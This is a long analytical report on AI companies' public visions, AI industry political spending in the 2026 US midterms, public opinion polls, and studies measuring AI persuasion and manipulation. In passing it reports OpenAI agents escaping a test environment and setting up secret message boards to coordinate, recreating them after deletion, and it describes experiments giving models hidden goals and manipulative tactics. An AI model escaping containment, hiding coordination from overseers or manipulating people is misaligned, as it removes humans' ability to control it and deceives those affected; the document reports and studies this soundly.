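Scholars of science and technology call visions like these sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined a sociotechnical imaginary as a vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that people hold collectively, perform in public and back with institutions. Their early examples were national visions of nuclear power. The US promoted it as "Atoms for Peace", and South Korea made it part of a story about becoming a developed country. Each vision described a source of energy, but also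 what sort of country people should want and who should be in charge of building it.

Barkett argues that AI companies now do what governments did then. When the head of a company building the technology predicts the end of disease, investors, journalists and ministers may plan around the prediction, as they probably wouldn't if an anonymous blogger made it. But people who dislike OpenAI's vision can't vote the company out as they could a government.

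A related field, the sociology of expectations, studies how making a promise helps it come true. For example, a company says superintelligence is five years away. Investors who believe it pay for data centres, and ambitious researchers take jobs there because they want to be there when it happens. The money and the researchers produce better models, which make the promise look more credible, so the next round of funding is larger. A more modest forecast might have been just as reasonable at the start, but it would have raised less money and so led to less progress.

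The field's name is an early example. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Merchant, who recounts this, says an earlier, more technical proposal had failed.

The loop can also run backwards if progress disappoints investors, because funding and researchers then leave and the field falls further behind its promises. This happened more than once in the twentieth century, in slumps known as AI winters. Expectations can attract funding for an attempt but cannot guarantee that it works. Essays alone could not have produced the recent run of mathematical results, for example.

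### Barkett's four rhetorical moves

Barkett read *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* closely and found the same four moves in both, despite their very different styles.

- Self-exemption. The author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei opens by saying that he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list AI's benefits. He then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and the lasting triumph of democracy.
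- Teleological naturalisation, which means presenting AI as the next step in a journey that history was already making. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of rival research programmes and investment decisions in three words: "deep learning worked".
- Qualified acknowledgment. The author admits a risk and then moves on with the forecast intact. Altman grants that jobs will change, but compares worried workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody now misses.
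- Implicit indispensability. The author describes a future that only a company like his can deliver, without mentioning sales, investors or competitors. Amodei's essay names Anthropic just twice.

Altman and Amodei share these rhetorical moves even though competitors would normally want to sound different from each other. Barkett therefore concludes that the rhetoric comes partly from their companies' position. The companies need the public to accept their authority over a dangerous and largely unregulated technology, and this way of writing helps them gain that acceptance. Such visions also discourage people from considering alternatives. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as the next stage of history is unlikely to ask whether a different institution should build it, or whether it should be built at all.

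### How well the analysis holds up

Two essays are a small sample, and their authors have a lot in common. Amodei worked at OpenAI for years before founding Anthropic, and his essay appeared within weeks of Altman's, which he could have read first. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and limits the claim to companies in the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic.

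The first move is also hard to find in Altman's essay, where he never disowns the role of prophet. Barkett's example is a sentence in which Altman says that the story will not be entirely positive but that the upside is tremendous. That sentence concedes a risk and moves on, which is the third move. So the essays seem to share three moves, while the first, which is the most striking, appears only in Amodei's.

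Barkett sometimes makes the authors sound surer than they were. Amodei, for example, wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". His five limits on progress are also his reason for expecting roughly a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay also presents AI as the continuation of a long history, in which civilisation has "bent towards putting more power in people's hands". He discusses risks at length, and nearly always concludes that the answer is to distribute AI widely. But he doesn't disclaim the role of prophet, and he is open about his company's importance. He says that most other labs serve institutions, and that the future will be better for everyone if Meta's principles lead. He is less open about how Meta makes its money. PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry, found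 that the essay never mentions advertising.

People who don't run AI companies also write as if AI were about to change history, so running one can't be the only reason to do so. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) equates slowing AI down with killing the people it would have saved. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

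The 2026 statements fit the four moves less well than the 2024 ones. Barkett judges a concession sincere if it narrows what the author goes on to claim. Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That allows for a future without superintelligence, which *The Intelligence Age* did not. But they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their limit doesn't yet narrow that claim very much because it has no numerical threshold and nobody to enforce it.

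Barkett also acknowledges having no evidence about readers, so the paper shows how the essays try to establish authority but not whether readers accept it. In the October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman admitted that the field had not done a great job of explaining why the benefits were worth the risks. He thought people heard a promise of another industrial revolution in which they would have no job and no control over their future.

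### Why do developers write these essays?

The simplest explanation is that the developers believe what they write. Altman and Musk were warning about superintelligence before either had an AI company's share price to protect. Roose traces Amodei's fears to the history of the atomic bomb. Amodei used to give every new employee a book about it, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. Szilard was the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pressed America to build the bomb before Nazi Germany could, and then fought to restrain its use. Someone who thinks like that could sincerely call AI a terrible danger and still race to build it. It is harder to tell what Altman believes, because many former colleagues told Roose that he says different things to different people.

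A more cynical explanation is that the essays are for investors. Axios suggests that an industry which needs hundreds of billions of dollars "may have no choice but to promise paradise". *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) argues that many of Altman's statements sound more like pitches than serious thought about the future. But this explanation can fit almost anything developers say or do. Promises of abundance attract investors, but warnings might too, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October 2026 and announced the delay to its next model a month later. Readers could see the delay as a costly act of conscience or as good marketing to investors who worry about lawsuits.

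Barkett sees the essays as a bid for authority. In this view, chief executives write about the fate of civilisation to establish themselves as people governments should consult about it. Barkett accepts that the essays are also signals to investors, but thinks the difference between the two motives matters for policy. Rules requiring companies to disclose their interests could correct a misleading sales pitch, but would do less about a government that believed only the companies understood the technology well enough to regulate it.

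Readers can judge specific policy proposals more easily than general visions because they can check who would gain. Zuckerberg asks for faster construction of data centres, continued limits on chip exports, looser rules on training data and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Platformer points out that each would help Meta. Distillation, for instance, would let Meta learn from the models of competitors ahead of it. Altman had a similar reception in April 2026 when he said superintelligence would require a "New Deal". Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

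Another test of developers' sincerity is whether they give anything up for their stated beliefs. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week delay is public and specific, but its effect is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Both actions are some evidence of sincerity, though neither company has yet given up anything that would stop it from competing.

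### Do warnings of extinction serve the companies?

Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, argues that stories about all-powerful AI help the companies that tell them, even when the story ends in extinction. By September 2026, AI leaders had spent weeks warning that the technology might soon wipe out humanity, and the extinction story was crowding out Trump's nationalist one. In Merchant's view, it also left Anthropic and OpenAI ready to make as much money as possible. If rogue superintelligence is the great problem of the age, the firms closest to building it look like the most important in the world and the natural ones to ask for a solution. Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from jobs and electricity bills, which worry many people now.

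This is a good account of who gains from the warnings, but it cannot show that they are false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, yet fire is a real danger. Nor does a chief executive who seems sincere make the warnings true. Judging them requires evidence about the risks themselves.

Many of the people who give the warnings also gain much less from them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to develop a way of slowing AI down. The signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. Meta argued the opposite soon afterwards. Employees often own shares, so they have a financial interest, but they would be unlikely to request a slowdown if they cared only about the share price.

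Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the warnings are wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. Evidence about the technology can count for or against that claim, and much of 2026's evidence has gone against the idea that these systems are close to their limits. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment, and recreated the boards after the company deleted them. This shows that a leading lab could not reliably contain its own models. But human extinction would still require far more capable systems and the failure of every later attempt to stop them.

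Torres (2026) accepts the danger and also distrusts the companies. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent, whatever they say about respecting democracy. In its November post, OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't explain how society would decide.

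## How are these visions promoted, and does the public accept them?

If society is to decide how far superintelligence should go, voters and politicians will make the decision, and most of them will never read a chief executive's essay. AI companies and their leaders have other ways to reach them, including political donations. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

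### Two networks with opposing aims

Most of the election money passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they operate independently of candidates. Two networks of these committees dominated.

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million of its funding to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

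Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and thinks Washington should not stop states from regulating AI unless federal law offers adequate protection. It also has an arm for each party. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, although Anthropic has disclosed giving it $40 million.

Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Yet filings examined by Koltai show that the non-profit Public First Action sent $24.3 million to its three super PACs. If the restriction covers all of Anthropic's money, other donors must have given at least that much, but outsiders can't check because the group keeps its donors secret. Such a restriction also has a limited effect, because a group with several donors can spend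 Anthropic's money on advocacy and other donors' money on elections.

The two networks disagree less than their feud suggests. Both support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. They mainly disagree about when federal law should replace state law.

Leading the Future looked much stronger than its opponents at first, but it lost support during the campaign. Hashim and Irwin (2026) recount in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

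Estimates of AI super PACs' total spending on congressional races differ, presumably because trackers include different groups. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker's total of $72.3 million, of which groups wanting light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stricter rules or less industry power spent $44.4 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Meta and Google supplied most of the more than $20 million that went into state races.

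### The fight over New York's 12th district

The networks' largest fight was over a June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First and its allies spent considerably more to support him. Estimates of the AI money in the race range from $21 million to $29 million, depending on which groups they include.

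Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and he later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI. Public First's candidate had lost, and Leading the Future had helped to defeat one supporter of regulation, but the winner supported it too.

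The attacks may even have helped Bores. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR, found that the many adverts, letters and texts seemed mainly to have made him better known among a large number of candidates.

However, winning a single seat may not have been the main aim. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs also spend money to send a signal to other politicians. A legislator in Ohio who sees $8 million spent against a colleague in New York may decide not to write an AI bill. If so, the spending could influence policy without changing any voter's mind, and that influence would not show up in election results.

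### Adverts that rarely mention AI

Super PACs funded by AI money mostly didn't try to persuade voters about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the adverts often never mentioned it. Leading the Future's money paid for an advert praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and for another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise ran adverts that were friendly or hostile to Trump, depending on the audience.

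The Tech Oversight Project, which keeps a library of more than 175 such adverts, also found that most do not discuss AI as an issue. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advert for Gober that came closest to the subject when it mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fortune (2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries' adverts in the Illinois primaries were mostly about resisting Trump and only occasionally alluded to the industries paying for them.

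There were exceptions, such as an early advert against Bores which warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. But we can learn little from most of the spending about whether the public accepts a developer's vision, because a voter who chose Gober for sounding loyal to Trump, for example, had not been asked about superintelligence.

Candidates' own campaigns talked about AI much more by the autumn, usually to attack it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Was this the AI election?* (2026) that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the party's suggested messages for its allies mentioned AI and data centres. A Trump-backed super PAC also attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. One advert in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning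 that AI might cause human extinction.

### The November results

The table shows four of the closest races in which the networks spent money.

| Race | Who spent on whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future's network, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
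| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future's network, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First's, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's network, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The largest of these bets was in South Carolina, where the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's support and used the nickname "Data Center Darline". Elsewhere, the Democrats backed by Public First won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that campaign against the industry's political power, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost.

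A candidate's party explains most of these results better than the AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the Democratic wave are hard to separate. In the Florida race, for example, the Democrat backed by the light-regulation network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. Taken alone, that result might suggest that voters wanted less regulation.

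Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had pro-AI records. This figure means little without the share of pro-AI members among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was similar, supporting AI made no visible difference to whether Republicans lost.

Local votes on data centres are more direct evidence, because people were voting on the industry itself. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). People tend to organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong, so these places were not a random sample. But a national Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

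### Why a high win rate shows so little

Super PACs like to publish the share of their candidates who won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that this figure is misleading when it includes many races the candidates were already likely to win. White's example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI industry copied. Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

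Suppose a group had backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to choose a side in the other 18 races, without affecting any of them. On average it would have won

(74 + 9) / (74 + 18) = 83 / 92 ≈ 90%.

Fairshake's side won 84 of the same 92 races (91%), so its record is almost exactly what a group with no influence and no skill at picking winners would achieve.

The AI networks also preferred safe seats in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Some observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

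Donors can benefit from spending on a safe candidate because the winner will remember who helped, but the win isn't evidence that anyone persuaded the voters. When a candidate loses, the money may still have had an effect.

### Lobbying, research and the media

Companies also lobby legislators directly. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU. That is well over half of what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle, though the figure presumably covers the companies' lobbying on all issues, not just AI. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $1.02 million, and Anthropic more than quadrupled its own to $1.56 million.

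An experiment suggests that stories about AI engage legislators about as well as expert information does. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some just described the think tank. Legislators clicked through to more material about as often from the stories as from the expert information, and less often from the plain description. A click doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently, but it matters who gets a busy legislator's attention.

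Funding research is a slower way to promote a vision, and the results don't always help the funder. Altman and OpenAI helped pay for a large American trial of a guaranteed income, an idea that fits the promise that machines will create abundance. The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and critics of the idea quickly used this finding. Funders may have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over the answers.

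AI companies also have interests in the media. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online talk show about the technology business, and promised to respect its editorial independence. Anthropic gives money to NPR, which disclosed this at the end of its report on AI election spending. These ties don't prove that the coverage is slanted.

X's handling of the data centre debate shows why ownership matters, though. In August 2026 it announced that its safety team had uncovered 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University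 researcher then found that most of the accounts X had blamed for the backlash had no engagement. The accounts may well have been Chinese, but posts that nobody liked or answered cannot explain why seven in ten Americans don't want a data centre nearby. Like OpenAI, Musk's companies need data centres and would gain if people thought the opposition was foreign.

### Paid influencers and fake accounts

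The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, published two investigations in November 2026 through its outlet Model Republic. The first, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, describes the network of fake accounts that Tadepalli thought sounded like a chatbot. In thousands of posts, the accounts promoted Nvidia, attacked limits on chip exports and defended Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

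If that claim is true, somebody else must have been running the accounts. Even if it is false, identifying the contractor doesn't establish who hired it. Motive alone doesn't establish that either, because Nvidia, its investors and its Chinese customers all stood to gain from the posts.

The second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concerns real people. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, over more than a year. Some articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, adds that some posts criticised Anthropic. Most of the posts showed no sign of payment. One was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI,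 a group linked to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz that does not reveal its donors.

The evidence of payment is therefore mostly circumstantial. Only one post was disclosed as an advert, which links Build American AI to that post but not necessarily to the others. The influencers had 14 million followers in total, according to *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026). The actual audience must have been much smaller, because many people follow more than one of the influencers and most followers don't see any given post.

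These posts at least argued about AI policy, unlike most of the election adverts. Their audience may have been Republican politicians and officials more than the public. Few voters follow the question of chip exports, which a small number of people in Washington can decide. Someone in Congress who sees 80 conservative commentators take the same position may think the party's base agrees.

### What the public believes

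Americans became more worried about AI in 2023 and have stayed worried. The Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In 2025 it was 50%, while only 10% were more excited.

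Answers to other survey questions have become more positive. Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% to 31%, though more than two-thirds still had little or no trust in them. Many people seem to have moved from thinking AI is harmful to thinking it does about as much good as harm. They could be getting used to the technology while remaining uneasy about where it is going.

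In March 2026 an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. This doesn't show a rise from the 50% in Pew's survey, because Pew measured how many people were more concerned than excited about AI. Someone who is equally concerned and excited can still think the risks are greater.

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public is. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The two groups were closer on regulation, and majorities of both worried more about the government doing too little than going too far. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

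In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults on superintelligence, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute, which campaigns for the kind of restraint the 64% favored, chose the wording. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, and it leaves out what people might give up by waiting, such as new medicines. But no plausible rewording would have produced a majority for fast, unregulated development.

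*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, found that Americans were among the most concerned about AI. Half were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. South Korea is rich and uses a lot of technology, so neither poverty nor unfamiliarity can explain its low level of concern. People in all these countries can read the same essays by AI chief executives, so domestic conditions must account for much of the difference, perhaps how far people trust their institutions or expect to share in the gains.

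### How much voters care

Polls from the 2026 campaign seem to contradict one another on whether AI mattered to voters:

- When the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.
- The research firm Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than that of any other.
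- In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The answers are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. People can choose only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and naming a subject in a question reminds them of it. A voter worried about her electricity bill might express the same worry by telling the New York Times that her main issue is the cost of living and telling NBC that data centres were a major factor. Hashim and colleagues think AI fed into broader worries about corruption, jobs and bills and played a small but meaningful part in people's votes.

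### Do messages about AI's future change opinion?

Critics such as Merchant argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this common worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the US and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or described its benefits.

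The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry whichever headlines they had read. Worrying more about one danger of AI apparently does not make people worry less about another.

The experiments address a narrower question than Merchant's, because they measured individuals' concern soon after they read some headlines. Newspaper space and legislative time are limited, so a month of hearings on extinction could displace hearings on electricity prices even if every voter worried about both. Showing people headlines once in a survey also doesn't reproduce what happens when they hear the same story for years.

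The results suggest that a simple message can change how people think about AI's future, at least briefly. As with other AI policies, many people probably have no settled view of superintelligence. But each person in the experiments read only one kind of message, while outside them developers and their critics are all sending messages at once.

### Has opinion moved towards any developer's vision?

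The optimistic visions have had little visible effect on public opinion in the United States. Altman and Amodei published their essays on abundance in the autumn of 2024. Pew found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI that year, and 50% in 2025. The essays might have prevented a rise in concern, but there is no sign that they won people over. More than a billion people now use AI assistants, so people can evidently find AI useful without wanting the future its makers describe. Zuckerberg's proposal to build data centres faster is particularly unpopular.

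Public opinion is closer to the stricter regulation that Anthropic and the Public First network have asked for, and fairly close to the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed in November 2026. Large majorities already wanted rules in 2025, before most of the spending, and OpenAI published its proposal only after the midterms, so this agreement doesn't mean the companies persuaded anyone. OpenAI may have moved towards the public. People who want AI regulated may also distrust every company that offers to help write the regulations.

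The largest recorded change, the 14-point jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, could have several causes. ChatGPT had just become famous, and many people were trying a capable chatbot for the first time. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. We can't tell from Pew's question how much of the rise came from the technology and how much from what its makers were saying about it.

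By 2026 events had given people more reasons to worry about AI. Hashim and Irwin attribute much of Leading the Future's trouble to a series of incidents in which AI systems went out of control, and to the backlash that followed. Voters had also seen data centres proposed near their homes and heard predictions about their jobs. This news helped campaigns that called for restraint and made it harder to win support by praising AI.

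## How could the contest be measured?

Polls can show that Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, but not whether anyone's words caused that worry, or whose. Researchers who measure AI persuasion have the same trouble tracing a change in belief to its source. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, but an argument's effect is harder to measure because it depends on the subject, the listener and whether the listener is paying attention.

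No single score can cover all of this. It helps to measure six quantities separately.

| Quantity | Best instrument | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What a system can do when told to persuade | Randomised conversations, with skilled humans as a comparison | Slow and expensive, so the results describe old models |
| What it tends to do unprompted | Repeated audits of its answers | Scripted users differ from real ones |
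| How many people it reaches | Companies' usage data, checked against population surveys | Companies choose what to publish, and people misremember what they did |
| How far people move | Experiments with a control group | Participants usually have to listen |
| How long the shift lasts | Questioning the same people again months later | Some of them drop out |
| Who controls the channel | Attention share, added up by owner | Gives a ceiling on influence instead of an estimate |

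A system can score highly on one of these and still have little influence. Suppose 30% of voters use an assistant, a fifth of those users ask it about a referendum, its answers move them by 5 points, and 15% of the shift survives until polling day. Average opinion across the electorate would move by

0.3 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.15 = 0.045 points.

All four inputs are invented, but a typical persuasion experiment would supply only the 5.

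### What a system can do

The contest between AI and expert persuaders is the best test of persuasive ability so far, because it compares the models with people of known skill. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the June preprint of that study, reports 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Few organisations could repeat a study of that size for every new model.

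A cheaper method is to have a second AI model play the person being persuaded or judge the arguments. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of this kind on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for donations, and in a third, it has to get its partner to say a codeword without noticing.

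The tests mostly ranked the models differently, which suggests that they don't all measure one ability. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. A model that refuses to play a con artist scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, and refusals lowered agreement by about a quarter. The type of task also seems to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation didn't agree with them or with each other. A developer that publishes one persuasion score should therefore say which task produced it, how often the model refused, and how it scored when it didn't refuse.

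Simulated listeners may also behave unlike people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader, not just before and after the conversation. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models playing the listener did not reproduce these patterns. An AI judge rated a simulator that explicitly tracked a set of related beliefs as much more human-like. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader ranked highest. A drawback of asking after every message is that people may try harder to be consistent.

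### Comparing the leading models

Chen and colleagues compared models from four companies in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. The topics were whether to raise the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition.

The first, in August 2025, included a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, conversations with the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by an average of 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an earlier study's result, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the participants. These comparisons show that a conversation is more persuasive than an advert among people who complete either, but the conversation also takes longer.

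In the second experiment, in November 2025, the models argued against each person's existing view. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which was to rely on facts.

| Model | Plain instruction (pp) | Instruction to use facts (pp) | Both combined (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
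| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least. With both instructions combined, the bottom of the ranking is fairly secure, but the top is less so. On the minimum wage, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and GPT-5 by 2.2 points, which could well be. The ranking also depends on the instruction. GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the one to use facts. The figures for each instruction are uncertain by several points, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive when told to use facts in the first experiment.

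Across 4,790 conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear association with how far people's views moved, which complicates the case for claim density. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a model may suggest calling a representative because the person is already changing their mind.

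Companies had replaced most of these models within a year. A ranking like this is useful mainly if someone repeats it with the same issues, instructions and type of participant, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the models.

### Measuring manipulation and its success separately

A model may be able to manipulate people but rarely attempt it, or attempt it often and fail. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which measured attempts and results separately. The study tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health.

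Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- A second group talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- A third group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

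Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3 (or £3 or ₹180) to a campaigning organisation. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of several days. The researchers explained at the end that the organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants believed money was at stake when they chose.

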